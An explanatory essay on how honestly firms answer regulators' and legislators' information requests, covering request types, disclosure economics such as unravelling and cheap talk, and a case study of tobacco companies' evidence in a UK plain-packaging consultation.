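# Do public information requests get honest answers from powerful firms?

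## What an information request asks for, and how honesty is measured

An information request formally asks a firm to state facts or views, whether or not the firm has to answer. Government agencies send these requests before writing rules, and legislatures send them before passing laws. Researchers and campaign groups also send them, usually to compare companies or press them to change. The firm's written reply is called its submission. Regulators depend on these exchanges because the people who make a product tend to know more about its faults than anyone outside the company.

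The same firm also has a stake in what the asker does next. Honestly reporting a fault may lead to a costly rule or a lawsuit, which a reassuring answer may avoid. The problem is acute in artificial intelligence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) point out that AI regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. Economists have built formal models of when a firm in this position gains by telling the truth. Testing these models against real submissions requires knowing what the asker requested and how an outsider could tell whether the answer was honest.

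### The kinds of request

Requests differ a good deal in how hard they press. The table follows US practice.

| Kind of request | Must the firm answer? | Does the public see the answer? | Open or itemised questions? | Does the law punish falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation (in US rulemaking, "notice and comment") | No | Yes, as a rule | Mostly open: comments on a draft rule | In principle |
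| Request for information (RFI) | No | Usually | Either | In principle |
| Committee hearing | Only under subpoena | Yes, unless the committee closes the session | Open: members choose what to ask | Yes |
| Letter from a single legislator | No | If either side releases it | Usually itemised | Probably not |
| Compulsory order | Yes | Only the parts the agency releases | Itemised | Yes |
| Outside questionnaire | No | Usually, in the asker's report | Itemised | No law aimed at it |

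In notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written responses from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. A request for information (RFI) usually comes before the agency has drafted anything, and two recent ones on AI had very different formats. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited up to 15 pages on any relevant topic. NITRD, the federal office that handled the replies, put 10,068 of them online as *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. NIST, the US standards agency, set numbered questions about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It let respondents skip any question and marked nine as priorities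 for those short of time. Both agencies told respondents to leave out confidential business information because the answers would go online, so some omissions from submissions follow the agencies' own instructions.

Hearings carry more weight than written comments, but they involve less compulsion than television coverage suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), witnesses often testify under oath, but many committees let the chair decide whether to swear them in, and committees get most of their information through voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) explains that members of Congress who do not chair a committee cannot issue subpoenas or open official investigations. They can write to a company, but they cannot force it to reply.

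By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, says it can order a company to answer specific questions in writing (FTC, 2025). The company may petition the agency to narrow or cancel the order. If the company fails to comply, the agency sends a notice of default, and after a 30-day grace period the company owes a penalty for each further day. The agency may publish parts of the answers when doing so serves the public interest.

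Outside questionnaires have no legal force. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked nine AI companies 34 questions for its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's only leverage was the grade, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators it scores.

Most of the table's last column rests on the federal false-statements law, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the text on GovInfo. The Congressional Research Service's *Lying to Congress* summarises a 1996 amendment that put false statements to Congress on the same footing as those to the executive branch, with one exception. Outside administrative matters, the law covers only investigations and reviews under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, so it probably doesn't cover a letter that one member sends independently.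 The law does generally cover false claims in comments to agencies, hence "in principle" in the table, but what such penalties achieve in practice is a separate question.

### Facts, forecasts and preferences

Most submissions mix preferences, statements of fact and forecasts, and only some of these can be lies. "We oppose a licensing scheme" is a preference, and a firm that lobbies for its own interest is not lying. "We had no security incidents last year" is a statement of fact, already true or false when the firm makes it. A forecast such as "Licensing would delay our next product by a year" may turn out wrong without being dishonest, but it is dishonest if the firm's own planners expect a delay of a month.

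The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, faced this distinction when it rewrote its truthfulness rule, published in the Federal Register (2003). The rule applies to investigations and to decisions on individual cases. The commission exempted most rulemaking, reasoning that it typically involves broad policy discussion and few specific facts for the commission to weigh. It still expected people to tell the truth in those proceedings, but it did not want to encourage "collateral wrangling" over whether they had. That worry is reasonable, since opponents could use accusations of lying to delay any contested rule. But the exemption depends on the type of proceeding rather than the type of statement. A company that invents a cost figure in an exempt rulemaking therefore does not break this rule, even though the figure is false.

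The wording of the questions also determines how much fact an answer needs to contain. The Action Plan request asked for the "highest priority policy actions", so a list of things the company wants is a complete reply. NIST asked for more by encouraging respondents to give concrete examples and case studies from their own experience, but most of its numbered questions are about agents in general, such as what security threats currently affect them and how mature the available defences are. A developer could answer all of these general questions well without mentioning any incident of its own.

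### Candour, and four ways to fall short of it

A submission is candid if it is true and includes everything the firm knows that the asker needs. Because candor depends on what the firm knows, a company that reports its test results in good faith is candid even if the tests missed a fault and its answer is therefore wrong.

The telecoms rule comes close to this standard. It bars incorrect statements of material fact and omissions that make another part of the statement misleading. US securities law uses nearly the same words, and *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) takes them as its definition of fraud. The telecoms rule also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for believing its written statements, so the company cannot plead ignorance of facts it never checked. Both rules cover only statements that the firm makes, so a company that says nothing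 about a whole subject breaks neither. A candid answer has to include more than these rules require, because the asker needs the missing fact whether or not its omission makes another statement misleading.

A hypothetical case shows the ways an answer can fail. A ministry asks a maker of gas heaters how often its products leak carbon monoxide. The firm has tested 50,000 heaters. Of these, 1,000 were units of one popular model that had been in use for five years, and 40 of those units leaked. None of the other heaters leaked.

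The firm could make a false statement: "Our tests have found no leaks."

The firm could commit an omission by accurately reporting that none of its new heaters leaked while leaving out the five-year tests. Such omissions are common in the cases that come to light. In one set of US shareholder suits that Dyck and colleagues draw on, 35% of the alleged violations were failures to disclose an underlying breach of the law. For instance, shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's sued because it had not told them how much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's.

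The firm could use misleading framing. It states in the summary that fewer than one heater in a thousand leaked, which is correct (40 in 50,000), but puts the figure for the popular model, one in twenty-five, in an appendix table. The firm has disclosed that figure, but has arranged the document so that a busy official will come away with the wrong idea.

The company could also stay silent about leaks, either by not replying or by replying at length on everything else. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index did not respond to its survey. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), named them as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Silence is easy to see but hard to interpret, because a company may have something to hide or may have no one free to fill in the form.

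Omission and framing often occur together, and the combination is usually called selective disclosure. The firm makes true statements but chooses them so that unfavourable facts are left out or hard to notice. This is much harder to prove than a false statement, because checking each sentence turns up no errors.

### How outsiders check an answer

Researchers can rarely see what a firm knew when it wrote its submission, so they look for an independent record to check the submission against. They use five kinds of record, and each leaves some doubt about whether the firm was honest.

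Internal documents are the strongest evidence of whether a firm answered honestly. If a lawsuit brings out the heater maker's five-year test report, and the report is older than the submission, then the firm had on file the fact that it denied. But the person who drafted the submission may not have read the report, especially in a large company. A single memo may also record one engineer's minority view. Collections of released papers are incomplete because lawyers ask for what helps their case and companies hold some papers back, so a search that turns up nothing does not clear the firm.

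A second account from the same company, given to a different audience, is quicker to find. Suppose the heater maker tells the ministry that it knows of no problem but tells its investors that it has set money aside for a recall. At least one of those accounts is incomplete, though the mismatch alone is not enough to tell which, and sometimes the two use different definitions. The Future of Life Institute made a similar comparison when it concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. That is evidence about sincerity, but it does not identify a false statement of fact, and it rests partly on the judgement of those who made the comparison.

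Physical measurement does not depend on the firm's word. A laboratory can buy fifty heaters, run them and record the gas. If the heaters leak, a claim that they do not is false. But the test does not show whether anyone at the company believed the claim, and a firm can often argue that the laboratory used the product in unusual conditions. Measurement also requires access, so outsiders can test an AI model that is on sale but not one that the developer keeps for internal use.

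The natural way to check a forecast is to compare it with what happens later. Suppose a manufacturer warns that a new standard will close its factory, the government adopts the standard, and the factory is still running five years later. The forecast was wrong, but it was insincere only if the manufacturer didn't believe it at the time, and the manufacturer may have since found a cheaper method that nobody foresaw. If the government drops the standard because of the warning, nobody learns whether the forecast was true.

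Former employees are another source of evidence. A former engineer can say who saw the test report, who decided to leave it out and why, and can tell investigators which documents to ask for. But insiders also misremember, hold grudges and see only their own part of the business. Many are not free to talk. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and it devoted 16 of its 34 survey questions to whistleblowing policies.

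The most convincing cases combine a measurement showing that the firm's statement was false with a document or witness showing that the firm knew. Even this evidence may not prove intent in the legal sense. Dyck and colleagues call all the fraud in their data "alleged" because the companies settled before a verdict. Executives have good reason to settle, since their liability insurance does not cover them if a court convicts them.

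Neither the number of sources in a submission nor agreement between respondents establishes honesty. Tran and colleagues counted the sources in 2,664 comments on US AI policy, which measures how much support writers offer but not whether their claims are true. Companies in one industry can agree because they share interests as well as knowledge. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the replies to NIST's questions on agents and found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that concern about these threats holds back adoption. This admission deserves some credit when it comes from companies that sell agents, because it is awkward for them, but it is not an independent check.

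### Why the exposed cases are a biased sample

Nearly everything the public knows about dishonest submissions comes from cases that somebody exposed. We cannot tell from these cases how often firms lie, because they leave out both honest answers and undiscovered lies. The same number of exposed cases could result from firms lying rarely and usually getting caught, or from firms lying often and usually getting away with it.

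To tell those worlds apart one needs to know how likely a deception is to come out. Dyck and colleagues estimated this for securities fraud at large US companies. Their starting point is a rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) ÷ Pr(caught, given fraud)

Records of lawsuits and enforcement show the numerator, the frauds that were caught, but not the denominator, all the frauds committed. To estimate the denominator, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed companies. All of its clients suddenly had to find new auditors, while journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for similar frauds. Dyck and colleagues compared how often older frauds then came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies.

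Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra scrutiny exposed fraud at three in every hundred Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at one in every hundred other companies over the same period. If fraud was equally common in both groups to begin with, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of it. The true share would be lower, because even the extra scrutiny will have missed some fraud. Earlier accounting research supports the assumption that the groups started out equal, since it found Andersen's audits no laxer than its rivals'.

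Dyck and colleagues estimated that 29% to 52% of misconduct surfaces in normal times, depending on how misconduct is defined. Their preferred estimate was 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which means that about two frauds stay hidden for each one that surfaces. From this, they estimated that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

Neither number applies directly to consultations and hearings. Professional auditors check company accounts, and shareholders' lawyers sue whenever a share price drops sharply. Hardly anyone is paid to check a consultation response after the deadline, so the detection rate for submissions is probably lower. How often firms mislead in submissions is also unknown, and the fraud figures do not help estimate it.

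The exposed cases are also unrepresentative. They lean towards large companies, because detection is more likely where there is money to be won. Dyck and colleagues studied only firms with more than $750 million in assets, where a possible payout is big enough to attract lawyers. The cases probably also lean towards outright falsehoods, which are easier to prove than a slanted summary, and towards old events, since internal papers can take years to come out. They include very little of what companies tell legislators' staff in private calls and briefings, although Congress gathers much of its information through such informal contact. To estimate how often answers are false, a researcher has to take a full set of answers to the same request, chosen before anyone knows which were false, and check them all against the same standard.

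## When a firm gains by telling, withholding or misleading

A firm's incentive to mislead the people who question it depends largely on whether they can check the answer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, sorts most earlier theory into two groups. One group assumes that a firm may withhold facts but cannot lie about them, because the asker can verify its statements. The other deals with cheap talk, meaning statements that a firm can make at no expense and that nobody can check. Real submissions contain both kinds of statement. A heater maker may report a leak test that the ministry could repeat, and then predict that a new standard will lead to job losses, which the ministry cannot test in advance.

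### Unravelling

When firms can prove their test results or withhold them, but cannot falsify them, those with excellent results will publish. The asker then thinks less of the firms that stay silent. The best of these can improve its standing by publishing too, even if its results are mediocre, and the asker's opinion of the rest falls again. Economists call this process unravelling, and in theory it continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosure.

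Suppose firms are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each wants the highest rating it can get. If all of them kept quiet, the asker would rate each one at the average, 50. Every firm above 50 would then disclose. The remaining silent firms would be between 0 and 50, so the asker would rate them at 25, and those above 25 would disclose too. The rating for silent firms would fall to 12.5, then 6.25, and the seventh rating would be below 1.

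Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and named a regulated firm facing a regulator as another case. He credited essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman. Milgrom's proof does not need the rounds of guessing. A firm can always get the rating it deserves by disclosing everything, so no firm will settle for less. A rational asker's ratings must also be right on average. Since the asker underrates no firm, overrating any firm would make the average too high, so every rating must be correct.

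The asker gets this result by assuming the worst that the firm's words allow, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". If a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, for example, a sceptical buyer infers that it does not exceed the standard by much. An official can read a firm's submission the same way.

Milgrom acknowledged that the proof assumes a lot. The buyer must be able to verify both the product data and the claim "I have reported everything I know". An agency reading a consultation response can sometimes verify the data, but it can almost never verify that the firm has reported everything it knows.

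He also considered a salesman who has more results than the buyer can absorb. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the salesman uses selective disclosure, reporting only the most favourable results. The buyer expects this and assumes that each unreported result is no better than the worst reported one.

In an invented example, a firm has ten test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and room in its summary for three. If it reports the best three, they will average about 82, although the typical score is 50. A reader who takes them as representative will overestimate the typical score by about 32 points. A sceptical reader avoids that mistake but still does not learn the other seven scores. If the asker chooses the three tests without knowing the results, their average is an unbiased guide to all ten.

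### Why firms stay silent anyway

Unravelling stops early when the asker can think of an innocent reason for silence. Economists have studied two such reasons in detail: disclosure may be costly, or the firm may not have the information.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled what happens when disclosure is costly to a firm. Disclosure can hurt a firm even when the news is good, for instance because competitors read it too. A firm with good news discloses despite the cost, while a firm with middling news stays silent. The asker knows that some silent firms are decent, so does not assume the worst. A higher fixed cost raises the level of quality below which firms withhold, as Richarson (2001) summarises the result in *Discretionary Disclosure*.

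On the scale from 0 to 100, suppose disclosure costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points of rating. Firms below some threshold t stay silent, and they average t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. Firms below 20 therefore stay silent, and the asker rates them at 10. If the cost is 25 points, half of all firms stay silent. If it is 50 points, no firm gains by disclosing.

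Richarson also reports Verrecchia's later result that, with a fixed cost, the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does the firm more damage. This gives an asker some reason to request an exact measurement instead of a general impression. Zhu, in slides on the 1983 paper, suggests that a fact may become less commercially sensitive over time, which would also lower the threshold. A firm might therefore release next year what it withholds today, though this would be of little use to an agency whose deadline has passed.

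However, costs cannot explain every silence. Managers are often reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that this happens because outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

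To see how much cover this gives, let quality be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that the firm knows its own quality. A firm that does not know has nothing to disclose and cannot prove its ignorance. A firm that does know discloses if its quality is above some threshold t. Two groups are therefore silent:

- firms that do not know, which make up a share 1 − p of all firms and have average quality 1/2;
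- firms that know and fall below t, which make up a share pt and have average quality t/2.

The asker rates a silent firm at the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

rating of silence = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A firm exactly at the threshold gets the same rating whether it speaks or not, so this rating must equal t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution simplifies to

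t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If the asker thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm has the information (p = 0.5), the threshold is 0.41, so the firm can safely hide any result in the bottom 41% of the scale. At p = 0.9, the threshold is 0.24. Even at p = 0.99, the firm still hides the worst 9% of results.

By the same formula, about 29% of silent firms are hiding something when p = 0.5, and about 68% when p = 0.9. The rest have nothing to tell. The asker therefore gains a lot by establishing that the firm must know. If the ministry has learned that the heater maker ran five-year tests, or if the law requires such tests, the maker can no longer pass for a firm that never ran them.

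A firm's decision to disclose also depends on what its audience already knows. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that the threshold for withholding falls steadily as investors become more likely to have the information already. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, show that public information can prompt a firm to volunteer more, rather than replace the firm's own disclosures. Both models concern share prices, not regulators, but they suggest that outside tests of a product may be valuable beyond the facts they uncover directly, because the tests also make it harder for the firm to stay silent.

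### Readers who are too trusting

All of this assumes that the asker draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption in the laboratory. In their simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on the disclosure or the silence. They also asked both sides to state their beliefs, so that they could distinguish a sender who misjudged the receiver from one who withheld for good reason.

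Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were correct on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Even a small share of trusting officials lets some low-quality firms stay silent. In the earlier example, quality lies between 0 and 100, disclosure is free, and every firm knows its own results. Let t be the quality below which firms stay silent. A share n of officials treat silence as no news and assume a quality of 50, while the others correctly assume t/2. If the firm cares about the average impression, the threshold satisfies t = 50n + (1 − n)t/2, so t = 100n/(1 + n). Firms below 33 stay silent when half the officials are trusting,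 and firms below 17 do when only one in five is.

Regulators have more experience than laboratory subjects, which might make them warier. But in the experiment, repeated feedback made subjects warier, and officials seldom get any. An official who reads a reassuring submission may never learn what it left out, or may learn it from a court case ten years later. A column on the policy site VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". An agency could do this by publishing a list of the questions each firm left blank.

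### Cheap talk

Preferences, predictions and claims about private plans are harder to handle because the firm cannot prove them. Suppose a regulator wants to give a product as much freedom as its safety warrants, and the firm wants slightly more. If the regulator took the firm's reports at face value, the firm would slightly overstate the product's safety. The regulator would learn to correct for this, the firm would exaggerate further, and precise reports would soon become uninformative.

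A firm can still report the rough truth when its interests partly match the regulator's. A firm whose product is dangerous wants a gentler rule than the regulator does, but it may not want one so lax that accidents ruin the whole trade. If so, it has no reason to claim that the product is perfectly safe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender in this position divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in.

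In the standard example, safety is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator wants to set the degree of freedom equal to the true safety, s. The firm wants s + b, where b measures the conflict of interest, or bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the degree of freedom the regulator sets and the one that side wanted.

When the regulator hears a range, the best response is to choose its midpoint. A firm whose safety lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other; otherwise firms near the border would switch. Its preferred rule, which is the border plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. Working this through, each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length w and there are N ranges, they fill the scale when

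Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, which limits how large the whole number N can be.

With b = 0.05, three messages are possible, and the borders fall near 0.13 and 0.47. The firm in effect says "serious problems", "some problems" or "broadly safe". The table shows the regulator's best possible outcome at different levels of bias. The last column compares the average squared error of the regulator's estimate with the error without any message.

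| Bias (b) | Most distinct messages | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

Cheap talk is thus useful when the two sides want nearly the same thing, but it quickly becomes less useful as their interests diverge. The reassuring messages are also the vaguest. At b = 0.05, "broadly safe" covers more than half the scale and "serious problems" covers about an eighth, so an official can learn more from an admission than from a reassurance, even when both are sincere.

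The table may be too optimistic for two reasons. First, the model always has an equilibrium in which the firm says nothing meaningful and the regulator ignores it, and the model doesn't guarantee that the two sides will find a better one. Second, the model assumes that a firm with a more dangerous product wants a stricter rule. A firm that wants no rule, whatever the facts, will send whichever message produces the least regulation, so its message carries no information.

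However, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) note in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* that people in laboratory games persistently share more than the theory predicts. They used an experiment with team decisions to test whether this comes from a preference for honesty or from how people reason about their opponents. In the great majority of cases where people told the truth strategically, doing so was also their best move given their beliefs about the other side. Conscience may still have been a motive, but this result gives little reason to rely on it when honesty is against someone's interests.

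Repeated dealings may help more. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews several extensions of the model. In one, by Krishna and Morgan, several rounds of two-way communication let the sender convey more than a single message would, which benefits both sides. The result depends on a partly random procedure that no agency uses, so it is only weak evidence that follow-up questions help. In another, by Olszewski, some senders always tell the truth and the rest want to be taken for truth-tellers. If they want this strongly enough, the receiver learns everything. A company that expects to face the same regulator for decades has some reason to protect its reputation in this way, more than a company fighting one decisive bill does.

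### When a lie pays

Many false statements fall between verifiable facts and cheap talk. The asker cannot check them today, but a leaked memo or a lawsuit may expose them later. For a firm that cares only about its own expected return, the condition for lying is simple:

gain from the lie > chance of detection × total loss if detected

The gain from a lie is how much more it brings the firm than the best honest option, including silence where the law allows it. The loss includes fines, damages, lost customers, having to give up the original gain, and being disbelieved next time.

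Suppose a false answer about leaks would save the heater maker a $20 million recall. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one-third of securities fraud is detected. If the false answer is equally likely to be exposed, the firm does better by telling the truth when exposure would cost it more than $60 million. If the chance of exposure is one in twenty, that figure rises to $400 million. The lower rate may be more realistic for consultation responses, and fines would then have to be very large to deter false answers.

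Delay weakens the deterrent further. If a firm discounts the future at 8% a year, a loss of $100 million in ten years is worth about $46 million today. The executive who approved the answer may also have left by then. The condition treats the firm as one person, but the gains and penalties can fall on different people. An employee who signs a false statement may face prison while shareholders keep the gain, or may collect a bonus while shareholders pay the fine.

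Treating silence as bad news can also make lying more attractive. Suppose a firm with a true quality of 0.1 could get away, at least for now, with claiming 0.8. If the asker thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm knows its quality, silence earns a rating of 0.41, so the lie adds 0.39. If the asker is 90% sure, silence earns only 0.24 and the lie adds 0.56, an increase of almost half in the gain from lying. Similarly, in Olszewski's model, a receiver who asks for more information may give the sender a new incentive to lie. An agency that wants to treat silence as bad news should therefore first make sure that false answers are penalized.

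### What the models predict for each kind of request

Consultations mainly collect preferences and forecasts, so most of the responses are cheap talk. A firm's answer should be most informative where the firm and the government want nearly the same thing, such as a workable reporting form, and least informative on whether there should be a rule at all. When a response does contain checkable facts, Milgrom's model predicts that the firm will choose the ones most favourable to it. A page limit, such as the 15 pages the National Science Foundation allowed for responses on the AI Action Plan, gives the firm a respectable reason to leave out the others.

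Inviting more respondents does not always solve this. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that if concealing or falsifying information is costly, then under some conditions each sender reveals more when the others do. If disclosing verifiable information is costly instead, each sender tends to leave it to the others, and the asker can end up worse off with more senders. An agency that receives thousands of comments may therefore still lack a fact that several companies hold.

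Numbered questions in a request for information make missing answers easier to see, which should encourage disclosure. But NIST told respondents to its questions on AI agents that they could skip any of them. This accommodated small organisations, but it also gave every large company an innocent explanation for not answering a question. In Dye's terms, NIST could not tell a firm with bad news from one with nothing to report.

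A legislator's letter about a particular incident leaves less room for this, because everyone assumes the company has looked into the matter. Silence should then look bad, which gives the company good reason to reply. If the letter comes from a single member of Congress, a false reply probably carries no criminal penalty, so the deterrent is mostly the chance of public exposure. The models suggest that the company will send a true but incomplete reply, covering the questions it is comfortable answering.

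Hearings make lying riskier, especially under oath, and let members ask again when an answer is vague. But the witness is often a chief executive who can plausibly claim not to know the details. At p = 0.5, that lets the firm withhold two-fifths of all possible results. A committee can reduce that share by sending its questions in advance or by calling the engineer who ran the tests, since neither a chief executive who has seen the questions nor the engineer can easily claim ignorance.

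If unravelling applies to outside questionnaires, the companies with the best records will answer first and readers will mark down the rest. This works only if a blank lowers a company's score enough to make answering worthwhile. Several AI companies did not respond, as one would expect if the penalty was too small. No law punishes a false answer to a campaign group, so a questionnaire that penalises blanks heavily but doesn't check the replies may lead companies to exaggerate instead of staying silent.

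Compulsory orders legally require a firm to answer and penalise false answers, so they should produce the most candid answers of all, at least on the points they itemise. The firm can still keep quiet about anything else. The penalty also deters lying only if the firm might be caught. If a fact exists only in the firm's own systems and no employee, document or outside test is likely to reveal it, even a very large fine adds almost nothing to the expected cost of lying.

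## How firms pick and present evidence in written consultations

In 2012 the UK Department of Health held a four-month consultation on standardised packaging for cigarettes. The proposed rule would remove logos, colours and brand imagery from packs, leaving the brand name and prominent health warnings. The four largest tobacco companies in the UK opposed it and published their submissions in full. Lawsuits had made many of the industry's internal documents public, so researchers could study both the evidence the companies cited and some of what they left out.

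### The sources behind "won't work"

The four submissions came to 1,521 pages, including 1,193 of supplementary material. Hatchard, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *A critical evaluation of the volume, relevance and quality of evidence*, traced 143 pieces of formal research in them and examined the 77 that the companies used to argue that standardised packs "won't work". They coded each of the 77 for its subject, links to the tobacco industry and whether it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. They did the same for the 37 studies in a systematic review the department had commissioned. That review had found strong evidence that standardised packs would be less appealing and make health warnings more prominent.

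| Evidence | Items | No apparent industry link | In a peer-reviewed journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, on standardised packs | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Companies, on other aspects of packaging | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Companies, on other topics | 51 | 47 | 30 |
| Government-commissioned review | 37 | 37 | 21 |

Only 17 of the 77 items the companies cited dealt with standardised packs. Fourteen of those had industry links, and none had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The companies also cited plenty of independent, published research, but nearly all of it concerned other matters, such as why teenagers start smoking. An official who checked only whether the submissions cited reputable journals would have been reassured.

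The comparison with the review is a little unfair to the companies, because the review was designed to collect studies on exactly this subject. Research is not false just because an interested company paid for it, but readers need to know who paid. According to Cancer Research UK's *Tobacco industry evidence on standardised packaging exposed as weak or off topic* (2014), most of the companies did not clearly state their connection to the research, though the consultation did not require them to. Cancer Research UK, a charity, funded the study and wanted tighter scrutiny of the industry.

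Studies of two other consultations found a similar pattern. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, analysed key comments on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should limit flavoured e-cigarettes. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to rely on sources that had conflicts of interest and were not peer reviewed. In New Zealand, *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* compared 57 submissions on e-cigarette rules. Peer-reviewed work made up 37% of the evidence industry cited and 64% of the evidence health organisations cited. However, 11 of the 18 tobacco-linked sources in the industry submissions had passed peer review, so an agency cannot use peer review to screen out research with industry ties. All three consultations concerned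 tobacco or nicotine. Makers of these products have an unusually bad record, so other industries may behave better.

### What the companies did with their sources

In *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014) checked whether two of the four companies, British American Tobacco (BAT) and Japan Tobacco International (JTI), described their sources accurately, which a count of sources cannot show. In the pages on whether standardised packs would work (15 from BAT's main submission and 26 from JTI's), they compared each reference to a published study with the study itself. One researcher coded the text line by line, and two colleagues separately coded a 13% sample. The team also read parts of three reports by experts the companies had commissioned.

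An experienced researcher needed 26 working days to check 105 pages, or about four pages a day. At that rate, checking half of what the four companies sent in would take 190 days. The department had received 2,444 detailed responses in all, so it is unlikely that any official checked the quotations this way.

Ulucanlar and colleagues found 28 cases of misleading quotation in BAT's 15 pages and 13 in JTI's 26. For instance, JTI reported that the government's review had found the "overall pattern of findings is mixed", but omitted the rest of the sentence, which said the findings tended to support a likely deterrent effect on smoking. The quotation is accurate but incomplete, which makes this a small case of selective disclosure.

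Some of BAT's statements about its sources were wrong. BAT claimed that daily smokers in an eye-tracking study looked at health warnings more on branded packs than on plain ones. The study concluded that plain packs made no difference to daily smokers and seemed to draw more attention to the warnings among non-smokers and light smokers. BAT also cited a survey of why people give up smoking and remarked that none of the main reasons involved packaging, but packaging was not among the answers respondents could choose.

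Other examples are less damaging. BAT quoted an FDA document as saying that the estimated effect of graphic warnings on smoking rates was "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero". BAT left out the start of the sentence, where the FDA wrote that both of its methods pointed to a fall in smoking and that its data sets were very small. But the FDA accepted in the same passage that the true effect might be zero, so BAT's reading was one-sided but had some basis.

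The companies also paid academics to criticise the published research. In five reports, JTI's experts examined 23 of the 37 studies in the government's review and judged all of them unreliable. The review had rated 21 of these studies medium quality and two high. Ulucanlar and colleagues call the experts' method "mimicked scientific critique", because the reports used the vocabulary of peer review but set standards that no study could meet. The experts and companies wanted proof that standardised packs changed how much people smoked. Nobody could gather that proof until a country introduced the packs, and JTI argued that results from Australia, the first country to do so, might not apply elsewhere.

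The companies relaxed these standards for evidence that helped them. BAT suggested, based on a single study, that plain packs might tempt teenagers as a "forbidden fruit", although the study's authors had warned that their findings were hard to generalise.

Some of the experts' complaints were reasonable in themselves. How attractive people say a pack looks is a weak guide to whether they will smoke. The word "mimicked" also implies bad faith, and the researchers who chose it specialise in tobacco control. The misquotations are stronger evidence because checking a quotation against the original takes much less judgement.

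The most serious finding is that none of the four companies mentioned the industry's own research on packaging while arguing that packaging does not affect smoking. The department had asked for any further evidence on tobacco packaging that respondents thought would be helpful. Internal documents released through litigation show that tobacco companies had researched packaging extensively, learned that a pack's style could change how smokers perceived the taste of a cigarette, and used packs to attract particular groups, including young people. Ulucanlar and colleagues treat the omission and the many citations on other causes of smoking as a single technique, which they call "evidential landscaping".

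This is close to a textbook case of selective disclosure, because what the companies submitted can be compared with the industry's own research on the same question. However, the companies may have given the department internal research in confidence. It is also less certain what JTI's staff knew in 2012, because JTI had not itself gone through the litigation that exposed its rivals' papers, and some of the documents came from R.J. Reynolds, whose international business JTI later took over.

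The sample is also narrow. Ulucanlar and colleagues chose the two companies deliberately, read about a fifth of their main submissions and looked only at the argument over whether the packs would work. They did not check health groups' submissions in the same way. The study therefore shows that two tobacco companies often misdescribed evidence, but not that they did so more often than their opponents.

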